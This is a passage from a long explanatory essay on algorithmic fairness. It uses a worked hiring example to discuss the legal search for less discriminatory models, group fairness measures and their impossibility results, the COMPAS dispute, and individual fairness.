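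This defeats the argument that a disparity is mathematically inevitable, but it doesn't give the employer a better model. The calculation allows rules that use each person's actual outcome, which isn't available to a real model when it makes a prediction. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time. But they found that a firm with full information could efficiently get very close to that rule, so the difficulty excuses a firm only for missing a tiny improvement.

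### How much accuracy a firm must give up

The employer loses nothing by using the second model in the table, but with the third it loses eight good workers out of 320. The law is unclear about whether the third model counts as an alternative. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while others require only comparable effectiveness. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view.

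Black and colleagues prefer the looser standard because Congress rejected the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Wards Cove*, which required alternatives to be equally effective. They also cite regulators who expected firms to bear some cost. In a 2021 bulletin, the Federal Housing Finance Agency described an underwriting model with a factor that greatly lowered the acceptance rate of Black borrowers but only marginally improved the model's predictions. The agency said continuing to use the factor would be unlawful. But regulators have been inconsistent. The housing department said in 2020 that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule one out.

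The best-known case in practice is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning and data about applicants' education to decide who gets a loan and at what price. After civil rights groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. According to Black and colleagues, it found that the model had a disparate impact on Black applicants and identified several alternatives that reduced that impact while performing comparably.

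Upstart and the monitor disagreed about what "comparably" should mean. The monitor proposed accepting an alternative model if its accuracy fell within the statistical uncertainty around the existing model's accuracy. Upstart did not accept this, and the monitorship ended without an agreement. In its final report, the monitor asked regulators for more formal and detailed guidance.

The monitor's standard is appealing because a firm that can't tell which of two models is more accurate has little reason to insist on the one with the larger disparity. But it makes the permitted loss of accuracy depend on the amount of data. If the first model selects 400 people and 320 of them do well, that number could easily have been anywhere from about 304 to 336 by chance, so the third model's 312 would pass. With 100 times as many people, the range would be about 31,840 to 32,160, and the third model's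 31,200 would fail, although the percentage loss is the same. A large lender could therefore reject an alternative that a small one would have to accept. It would be more sensible to compare the loss from lower accuracy with the reduction in disparity, though someone would then have to decide how much a smaller disparity is worth.

A firm can also dispute which group's accuracy counts. Under the definition in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately. The second model in the worked example does not qualify because it lowers accuracy for group A from 71% to 68%, even though it raises accuracy for group B from 69.5% to 74%. A court that adopted this definition would exclude any alternative that reduces errors for one group by increasing them for the other. The paper also proposes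 a statistical test that starts by assuming no alternative exists, so a plaintiff with little data would usually lose.

### Whether the gain survives in use

A developer who tries 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap between groups has partly selected for luck. Some models show a small gap only because of who happened to be in the data, and their advantage shrinks when new people apply.

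A plaintiff who has seen all the data can nearly always produce a model that scores better on it than the firm's. In an extreme case described by Laufer and colleagues, a rule selects every past applicant whose record shows good performance, and the same share of each group among recent applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but would be useless for choosing anyone else. Complex models can do something similar less obviously, by memorising their training data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative as a model that one can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the firm's in future, with a significantly smaller disparity. A judge would have to consider, for instance, whether the plaintiff's model is much more complicated than the firm's.

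To see how much a simple search achieves, researchers trained 10,000 versions of each of several models on two public data sets. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of people, and measured that version's gap on another set. The larger data set, Adult, contains census records, which the models use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

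| Model trained on Adult and retrained on resampled data | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in usefulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision tree | −4.5 percentage points | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 percentage points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | −1.0 percentage point | +0.012 |

The changes are relative to the average of the versions drawn. All three reductions in the gap were statistically reliable, and the random forest also became slightly more useful. On the much smaller German Credit data set, which had only a small gap to start with, the search produced no reliable reduction. The version it picked had the smallest gap on new people only about 1% of the time, about as often as a random choice among 100 would.

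In the audits by Gillis and colleagues, the improvement persisted on new data in 15 of 18 cases. They think linear models helped, because simple models are more likely to work on people outside the training data. The size of the improvement still depended on the population. When they simulated a market where fewer people repay, the reduction on the credit data fell from 10.6 percentage points to 4.4.

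Suppose a firm has two models that look identical during development and picks one arbitrarily. A year later, it learns from records of actual applicants that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues suggest using only the data the firm had at the time to judge whether it did wrong, but all the data to decide which model it should use from now on. That seems fair to both the firm and applicants, although they leave open whether a court should hold a firm liable for a result it could not have foreseen.

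### When a firm may stop searching

Critics of a duty to search object that the search would never end, because one more attempt might always produce a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule for the simplest kind of search, in which a firm repeatedly retrains models that all meet its business needs and keeps the one with the smallest gap.

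The firm first decides how much reduction in the gap would justify the cost of training another model. It should stop when the expected reduction from one more attempt falls below that amount. This expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. After t models, with t greater than 1, the chance of an improvement is at most

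1 − ((t − 1) ÷ δ + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1)),

and this ceiling holds throughout the search with probability 1 − δ. The improvement can't be larger than the remaining gap.

Suppose the employer has trained 100 models and the best has a gap of 12.5 percentage points, like the second model. With δ = 0.05, the chance that the next model has a smaller gap is at most 7.4%, so the expected gain from training it is at most 0.074 × 12.5, or about 0.9 points. After 1,000 models with no further improvement, the expected gain is at most 0.12 points. The employer can show this calculation to a court as evidence that more retraining would have achieved little.

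Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, using three common types of model. They trained about four million models, at an estimated computing cost of $165. Models from the same training process often differed by about 20 percentage points in disparity but usually by less than five in accuracy. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. A firm following the rule would typically train tens of models more than necessary.

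These results make it hard to argue that a basic search is too expensive, at least for small models. But each training set came from a sample of only 3,000 people, and lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more. With more data, each model takes more computing to train, and the models probably differ less from one another, so a search may find less. The guarantee also covers only one training process. A firm that retrains a model 1,000 times without questioning its use of college reputation can obtain a strong guarantee and still miss the second model in the worked example.

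### Who has to find the alternative

Title VII leaves the search for a less discriminatory alternative to the plaintiff, and housing regulations issued in 2013 did the same. Black and colleagues want courts to ask about alternatives earlier, when the employer has to prove business necessity. They argue that a model is hardly necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally good one with less disparate impact.

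Some older law supports requiring employers to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. In 1993, after Congress had amended Title VII, another appeals court applied similar reasoning to a pizza company's ban on beards, which excluded Black men more often because they are more prone to a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. The company had not shown that it couldn't make medical exceptions. The Uniform Guidelines, while they remain in force, also direct employers to investigate alternatives when they validate a test.

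The practical argument for a duty to search for a less discriminatory model is stronger than the legal one. A developer already compares many models for accuracy and can compare their disparities with little extra work, whereas a plaintiff has to obtain the data, hire experts and repeat the work years later. The legal argument is weaker because Congress addressed alternatives in a separate provision and required the plaintiff to demonstrate them, so a judge who follows the text closely may refuse to make employers prove anything about alternatives first.

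The choice of rule could decide the worked example. If the applicant must find the alternative and can't get the employer's data, the employer wins with its first model. If she gets the data and finds the second model, and the employer refuses to adopt it, she wins. If the employer must prove that it searched, it loses when it has no record of a search, even if nobody finds the second model.

The lawyers Matthew Scherer, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich proposed in 2019 that an employer should be liable only if it had considered a less discriminatory model and rejected it. This rule would reward employers for not looking for one. It would also punish some who looked in good faith, because employers who search honestly often reject the model that later proves to have the smallest gap, as experiments by Laufer and colleagues show.

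Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, try to make the plaintiff's task easier with a method that estimates the best combinations of accuracy and equality possible for a model of a given size. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, fits a curve to their results, and extrapolates to the size of the firm's model. If the firm's model is far from the curve, a better one should exist. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the firm trained it on. Because the plaintiff doesn't need the model itself, there is less conflict over trade secrets.

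Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, and their formula covers one measure of accuracy and one of disparity. The method also has a legal weakness, because courts have held that an alternative can't be hypothetical or speculative, and a point on an extrapolated curve is not a model an employer could adopt. The method may be more useful earlier in a case, to persuade a judge that the firm should hand over its data or run a search itself.

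Few precedents answer these questions, because cases seldom reach the third step and enforcement actions usually end in settlements. Lenders still search for less discriminatory models more than other firms do, because regulators have long examined them for discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work on fair lending, found that financial institutions do a basic level of testing that is largely absent elsewhere, but that their search methods vary widely.

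States can demand such testing even when federal agencies do not. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at the college an applicant had attended, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up a system to oversee them. An obvious first alternative would have been the same model without the college default rate, and comparing the two would have required little more than retraining.

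## Comparing error rates and calibration between groups

Most of the searches for a less discriminatory model try to narrow the gap in selection rates. But an applicant from group B who would do the job well may care more about whether good workers from B have the same chance of being selected as good workers from A. Finding out requires comparing the model's mistakes across the two groups, and computer scientists have proposed several ways to do this.

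### Measures of group fairness

These are the figures for the employer's first model:

| Measure | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | Applicants the employer selects | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| True positive rate | Good performers the employer selects | 240 of 354 (67.8%) | 80 of 182 (44.0%) |
| False positive rate | Poor performers the employer selects | 60 of 246 (24.4%) | 20 of 218 (9.2%) |
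| Predictive value | Selected applicants who would perform well | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Equality between the groups in any of these rows is a possible standard of group fairness, and the first model achieves it only in the last row. The employer can point out that the people it selects from each group are equally likely to do well. A rejected applicant can reply that a good worker from group A has a 68% chance of selection, while an equally good worker from group B has only a 44% chance. Group A also benefits more from mistaken hires, since nearly a quarter of its poor performers get jobs, a higher share than in group B.

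Calibration is similar to equal predictive value, but it compares people who have the same score instead of everyone above the cut-off. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values. If the employer in the example also selected everyone who scored 0.5, 69% of those selected from group A would perform well but only 62.5% of those from group B, because a larger share of those selected from B would have the lower score.

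### Why the measures conflict

In a group of N people with base rate p, the employer selects p × TPR × N good performers and (1 − p) × FPR × N poor ones, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If PPV is the predictive value, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV poor performers for every good one among the people selected. Putting these together gives an identity that Chouldechova used to show the conflict:

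FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

It holds in both groups:

- Group A: (0.59 ÷ 0.41) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.678 = 0.244
- Group B: (0.455 ÷ 0.545) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 0.440 = 0.092

The predictive value is the same in both groups, but p/(1 − p) is 1.44 in group A and 0.83 in group B. If the true positive rates were also equal, A's false positive rate would be about 1.7 times B's. So when base rates differ, an employer that selects any poor performers can equalise at most two of the three measures.

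Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates too. A group's selection rate is

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates can be equal only if the TPR equals the FPR. Good performers would then be no more likely to be selected than poor ones. Calibration also conflicts with equal selection rates, because a group's calibrated scores average to its base rate. Two groups with different base rates therefore have different score distributions, and their selection rates must differ at some cut-off. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a general result that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

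The best-known theorem concerns scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

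They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. The reason is fairly simple. Let g be the average score of good performers and h the average score of poor ones. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of good performers, so pg + (1 − p)h = p, which gives

h = p/(1 − p) × (1 − g).

If g and h are the same in both groups but p differs, g must be 1 and h must be 0, which means prediction is perfect. In the worked example, good performers average 0.68 in group A and 0.58 in group B, while poor performers average 0.46 and 0.35. The theorem applies to any method of scoring people, including human judgement.

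### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. None of the tool's 137 questions was about race. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low risk.

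Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that defendants labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated. ProPublica had compared error rates, while its critics had compared predictive value and calibration, so both could be right about the numbers.

Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. According to the records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the identity implies a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their true positive rate was actually higher, which widened the gap. Some critics thought ProPublica had counted too many people as high risk, but a large gap remained at the stricter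 cut-off they preferred.

The gap in false positive rates matters if courts punish people more severely for a high-risk label. Suppose the label adds ten months to a sentence and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then serve two months more on average than white defendants.

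COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A judge who took the scores at face value would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending.

### How much the conflict matters in practice

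The theorem rules out exact equality, but few people would insist on that. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed small differences between groups. In experiments on five real data sets, they found many models that nearly equalised true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values, even when base rates differed moderately. Having fewer places to fill could make such models easier to find.

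The numbers in the worked example would allow one. Suppose a different model selects 260 people from group A, of whom 212 would perform well, and 140 from group B, of whom 108 would.

| | First model: A | First model: B | Different model: A | Different model: B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True positive rate | 67.8% | 44.0% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| False positive rate | 24.4% | 9.2% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
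| Predictive value | 80.0% | 80.0% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| Rejected applicants who would have performed well | 38.0% | 34.0% | 41.8% | 28.5% |

Both models select 320 good performers, and in the first three rows the different model keeps the groups within 5 percentage points of each other. But the gap in the last row grows from 4 points to 13, so a rejection from the different model is much weaker evidence of poor performance for someone in group A than for someone in group B.

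Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why unfairness tends to move around like this. They consider scores that are accurate on average for the whole population, though not necessarily for each group, and prove that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group shares.

Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score, and imbalance is the gap between their scores among people with the same outcome. Both are weighted averages that give the most weight to scores and outcomes with many people from both groups. The last term is group A's share of the good performers minus its share of the poor performers.

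In the worked example, the mean squared error is 0.189, and group A makes up 66% of the good performers and 53% of the poor ones. The right-hand side, which Elzayn and Goldin call the "total unfairness budget", is therefore 0.189 × 0.130, or about 0.025. Because the scores are calibrated in both groups, all of this total is imbalance. The average score is about 0.10 higher in group A among both good and poor performers. Halving the model's squared error would halve the total.

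When Elzayn and Goldin tried several methods of making a model fairer on the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. Methods that made the model less accurate also increased total unfairness. An employer therefore has a reason to look for better information about applicants before rebalancing its existing scores. But a small total doesn't guarantee that the model is fair, because an advantage for a group at one score can cancel a disadvantage at another.

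All these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to how an institution classifies them, for example by complying with a rule to avoid a fine. The institution can equalise the error rates and then adjust the fines until both groups comply equally often, which removes the conflict. But it may have to fine members of one group more than members of the other for the same classification. An employer that did this by paying the groups differently for the same job would commit disparate treatment.

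### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive value matters mainly for what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. How to treat someone also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Because untreated rabies is fatal, a doctor may recommend rabies injections for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies. A juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

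Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. In hiring, the false negative rate is the share of good performers the employer rejects. A difference in this ratio may mean that the decision-maker weighs mistakes differently for the two groups, like a jury that convicts Black defendants on weaker evidence. In the worked example, the ratio is 24.4 ÷ 32.2, or 0.76, for group A and 9.2 ÷ 56.0, or 0.16, for group B. The employer used the same cut-off for everyone, even though the difference in ratios makes it look as if applicants from A got the benefit of the doubt.

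Hellman accepts that different base rates can produce this pattern, and treats it as a reason to investigate. The recorded base rates may be wrong, for instance because arrests depend on where the police patrol. If they are accurate, they may result from an earlier injustice that the decision would compound. Both concerns are about the base rates, so someone could raise them without calculating error rates. Hellman answers that the error rates show how the difference in base rates affects people, which makes it more important to check the data.

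Corbett-Davies and Goel are more sceptical. They think a decision is fair if it holds everyone to the same standard. Whether it does so depends on how it treats people near the cut-off, but error rates also depend on people far from it. Suppose another 100 people from group A apply, all with a score of 0.2, and the employer rejects them all. If 80 of them would have performed poorly, A's false positive rate falls from 24.4% to 18.4%. The gap between the groups narrows, even though the employer hasn't changed how it treats anyone.

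Equalising error rates can also do harm. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were arrested again for a violent offence. Suppose a court thinks it should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of such an arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The court would then detain some white defendants it considers safe enough to release, and release some Black defendants it considers too dangerous. If violent crime mostly affects the offender's own community, Black residents would suffer much of the resulting harm. Another way to equalise the rates was to discard information about Black defendants until the predictions for them were barely better than chance.

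Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everyone. This is a good argument against requiring equal error rates, but it depends on how much the decision-maker knows. They also show that calibration does not prevent a decision-maker from ignoring information. A bank could score applicants only by postcode and turn down nearly everyone in poor districts, including people with excellent credit records, and its scores could still be calibrated by race. In the worked example, an employer that looked only at group membership could give everyone in A a score of 0.59 and everyone in B a score of 0.455. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the employer would fill all 400 places from group A, and the true positive rate for B would be zero. Unequal error rates are therefore a good reason to check what information a decision-maker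 has ignored, even if making them equal is a bad goal.

### The coin example

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an imaginary case to argue that fairness requires none of these equalities except calibration. Each of 40 people gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above half. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, these are the results:

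| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate: coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The rooms differ on every measure except the base rate, yet the algorithm makes the best predictions possible and treats nobody unfairly because of their room. Hedden concludes that an algorithm can be fair without meeting any of these standards. The example does not rule out calibration as a requirement, because the algorithm gives each person the true probability as a score. Hedden also favours keeping calibration because, without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups.

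A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that these measures are not necessary for fairness in every system, but argues that the coin example is unlike most automated decisions in use today. One difference is that the label on a coin contains everything anyone could know about how it will land, whereas an applicant who scores 0.5 may be certain to do the job well, and a better test might have shown this. If an employer chooses inputs that identify good workers in group A more reliably than in group B, that choice disadvantages good workers in B.

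Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room assignment, affects the features people have, and that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. Hellman doesn't regard them as proof either, so their views are closer than they appear. They still disagree about calibration, which Hedden thinks fairness may require and Hellman connects mainly with belief.

The best measure may also depend on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. By the same reasoning, true positive rates are the natural comparison in hiring, since good workers whom the employer rejected have the strongest complaint.

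Public opinion doesn't clearly favour equality on any measure. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. When models trained separately on each racial group were equally accurate, participants preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer for the combined system's accuracy to differ too. The researchers recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data-science groups, so the wider public might answer differently.

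### What courts compare

American disparate impact cases begin with selection rates, but an employer can justify unequal rates. Raghavan and Kim stress in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

Equal error rates would not protect an employer from a claim. The different model described above has nearly equal true positive rates but selects 43% of group A and 35% of group B. That gap is statistically significant, and the employer might still have to justify it. Equal predictive value does not defeat a claim at the first step either, but it helps the employer at the second as evidence that the model works for both groups.

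A plaintiff might persuade a judge more easily by showing that good workers from group B have a 44% chance of selection and good workers from group A a 68% chance. But a real employer has performance records only for the people it hires, so it can calculate the predictive value but neither error rate. Courts have the same problem, because nobody finds out whether detained defendants would have reoffended. An expert could estimate the error rates from employees hired before the model came into use, but those employees had already passed the employer's earlier selection process.

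## Individual fairness and where it conflicts with group fairness

An employer can equalise any of these group measures and still treat individual applicants badly. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) give the example of a firm whose auditors check that it interviews enough minority candidates. The firm can pass by inviting the right number while taking little care to choose the strongest, who might have been hired. They therefore proposed individual fairness, which requires a decision-maker to treat people alike if they are alike for the purpose at hand.

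### The condition

Their method starts with a measure of distance between people, d(x, y). It runs from 0, for two people with no relevant difference, to 1, for two people who are completely different in the relevant respects. The decision rule gives each person a chance of each outcome, and it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people. Here M(x) stands for the chances that the rule gives to person x, and D measures how much two people's chances differ. When the only outcomes are selection and rejection, two people's chances of selection may differ by no more than the distance between them.

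In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) illustrates this with two college applicants who have nearly the same grades and test scores, so the distance between them is only 0.01. A model gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other, who comes from a poorer family, 70%. The difference of 0.2 is far more than 0.01, so the model violates individual fairness.

A firm may use any rule that meets the condition, and standard optimisation software can find the one that best serves its interests. But Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the distance, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, instead of the firm choosing it, and that it should be public. They admit that obtaining a suitable distance is one of the hardest parts of their approach, and that in practice it will probably be only society's best approximation.

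In the worked example, the obvious distance is the difference between two applicants' scores. Two people who both score 0.8 must then have the same chance of a job. Someone who scores 0.5 may have a chance up to 30 percentage points lower.

### Equal selection rates, cut-offs and lotteries

Suppose the employer wants to select 40% of each group, which means 240 people from group A and 160 from group B. To get as many good workers as possible, it takes 240 of the 300 people in A who score 0.8. From B it takes all 100 who score 0.8 and 60 of those who score 0.5. Compared with the original decisions, 60 people from A who score 0.8 lose their places to 60 people from B who score 0.5. The number of good performers falls from 320 to

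240 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.5 = 302.

This breaks the condition, because a score of 0.8 guarantees a job in group B but gives only an 80% chance of one in group A, if the employer draws lots. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the technical research, describes how equalising groups can mean treating similar people differently, while strict consistency between individuals can preserve gaps between groups.

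The original cut-off breaks the condition too. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 are only 0.3 apart, but the employer selects everyone with the higher score and nobody with the lower one. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, prove that yes-or-no decisions in general have this problem. If applicants are lined up so that each differs only slightly from the next, and the employer selects some and rejects others, the decision must change somewhere between two neighbours who are almost identical. Fleisher cites a similar complaint by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age.

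The employer could meet the condition by holding a lottery in which each applicant's chance of selection is their score minus 0.136. That gives chances of 66.4%, 36.4% and 6.4% for the three scores, and fills 400 jobs on average. About 274 of the people selected would perform well. With this distance, no other rule that meets the condition and fills 400 jobs would select more good performers.

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Would perform well | Meets the condition |
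|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original cut-off | 50% | 25% | 320 | No |
| Equal selection rates | 40% | 40% | 302 | No |
| Lottery weighted by score | 45.4% | 31.9% | 274 | Yes |
| Same chance for everyone | 40% | 40% | 214 | Yes |

The employer hires 46 fewer good workers with the weighted lottery than with a cut-off, and about 18 of the jobs go to people who scored 0.2. Few employers would accept that. But the lottery also nearly halves the gap between the groups, from 25 percentage points to 13.5, because a cut-off turns a moderate difference in scores into the difference between a job and no job. Individual fairness can therefore help the group that is behind. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) also uses randomised rules to pursue individual fairness, and examines whether such rules can satisfy group measures as well.

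The result also depends on the scale of the distance. If the employer declared that a gap of 0.3 in scores makes two people completely different, the distance between them would be 1 and the original cut-off would pass. An employer that sets its own scale can therefore easily pass, at least when its scores are as coarse as these. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), most research tries to improve the measure of distance but leaves it unclear how close two people must be to count as similar, which makes audits inconsistent.

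### When the condition guarantees equal selection rates

Dwork and colleagues also worked out how large a gap between groups can remain when a rule meets their condition. The limit is the "Earthmover distance" between the groups. This is the smallest total movement needed to rearrange one group so that its members are distributed like the other's, as if shovelling one heap of earth into the shape of another. To match group A, a quarter of group B would have to move from 0.5 to 0.8, and a fifth would have to move from 0.2 to 0.5:

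0.25 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.135.

So a rule that meets the condition can leave a gap of at most 13.5 percentage points, which is exactly the gap the weighted lottery leaves. The condition guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the two groups have nearly the same distribution.

A rule can still produce equal rates without this guarantee. Giving everyone a 40% chance meets the condition and equalises the rates however much the groups differ. But in the worked example it is the only rule that does both, unless the employer sometimes gives lower scorers a better chance than higher scorers.

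*FairBED* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in the choice of inputs. A model that uses no information about people treats them all alike, so there is no disparity between groups. Adding inputs lets the model respond to relevant differences between individuals, but also introduces any group disparity those inputs contain.

For groups that differ a lot, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring equal selection rates, keeping the condition within each group, and relaxing it between groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) likewise concludes that giving up individual fairness across groups makes it possible to have it within groups alongside group fairness. In the worked example, the employer could run two lotteries:

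- Group A: chance = score − 0.19
- Group B: chance = score − 0.055

Each group then has an average chance of 40%, and about 270 of those selected would perform well, only four fewer than with the single lottery. But two people with the same score have chances 13.5 percentage points apart if they belong to different groups.

One could also justify these two lotteries by arguing that the original distance was wrong and that scores in group B should count as 0.135 higher. With that correction, the lotteries meet the condition for everyone. Dwork and colleagues compare such adjustments to the practice of colleges that add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, the American admissions test. On this view, the original scores don't fully reflect abilities that people had no chance to develop.

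### What a score leaves out

A score is an average, so people with the same score can differ a great deal in ability, and people with different scores can be equally able. The 60 people from A who lose their places under equal selection rates seem to have a strong complaint, since they scored 0.8 and their replacements scored 0.5. But 12 of the 60 would not have performed well, and 30 of their replacements would. Those 30 are better workers than the 12, although the employer can't tell who they are. Using the score as the distance between people means choosing to ignore these differences in ability.

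Friedler and colleagues distinguish what a decision-maker would like to know from what it can record. The "construct space" contains the real qualities, such as how well an applicant knows the job, and the "observed space" contains substitutes such as years of experience. Individual fairness is about people who are close in the construct space, which nobody can see, so applying it requires an assumption about how the two are related. They describe two such assumptions:

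- "What you see is what you get": the records are accurate enough to compare people's real qualities.
- "We're all equal": the groups have almost the same distribution of real qualities, so any large difference in their records comes from something else.

They prove that rules based on individual similarity can achieve fairness if the records are accurate, and that rules equalising groups avoid discrimination if the groups are really equal. But treating people with similar records alike passes on any bias in those records, and equalising the groups when the records are accurate means treating equally able people differently.

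*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same assumptions to outcomes such as reoffending. Arrest records measure reoffending accurately only if police are equally likely to arrest members of each group for the same crime.

Friedler and colleagues allow a second interpretation of "we're all equal". Under this interpretation, the groups may differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, but they require different evidence. An employer can use blind ratings to check whether supervisors underrate group B, but no such check can establish whether the employer should disregard the effects of bad schools.

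Real cases may fall between the two assumptions. In the earlier variation on the worked example, supervisors recorded a fifth of group B's good performers as poor. If the employer corrected for this, scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in B would become 1, 0.625 and 0.25. A weighted lottery using the corrected scores would select 40.9% of A and 38.7% of B. This would shrink the gap from 13.5 points to 2.1, and the remaining gap would reflect a true difference in base rates. If the employer made the rates exactly equal without a lottery, it would still replace 60 people who score 0.8 with 60 who score 0.625, but it would select about 10 fewer good performers instead of 18 fewer.

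### Whether the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle. Once a decision-maker has decided why the groups' records differ, it can find a suitable measure of either kind:

| Why the groups' records differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity based on the records as they are | Equal calibration |
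| Unjust structures | Similarity after adjusting for group | Equal selection rates |

Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points on average. It can equalise admission rates, or it can treat a score of 1500 from that group like a 1600 from the other. Binns also imagines a bank whose clerks gave men more time than women to repay, so that women's records look worse. The bank can adjust the records or equalise the results. Under either method, a man may object that he lost a loan to a woman with a worse record, and the bank can answer that her record understates her reliability.

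The conflict arises when someone combines measures from different rows of the table, such as unadjusted similarity and equal selection rates. Binns regards this as a disagreement about what caused the difference between the groups and which causes people should be responsible for.

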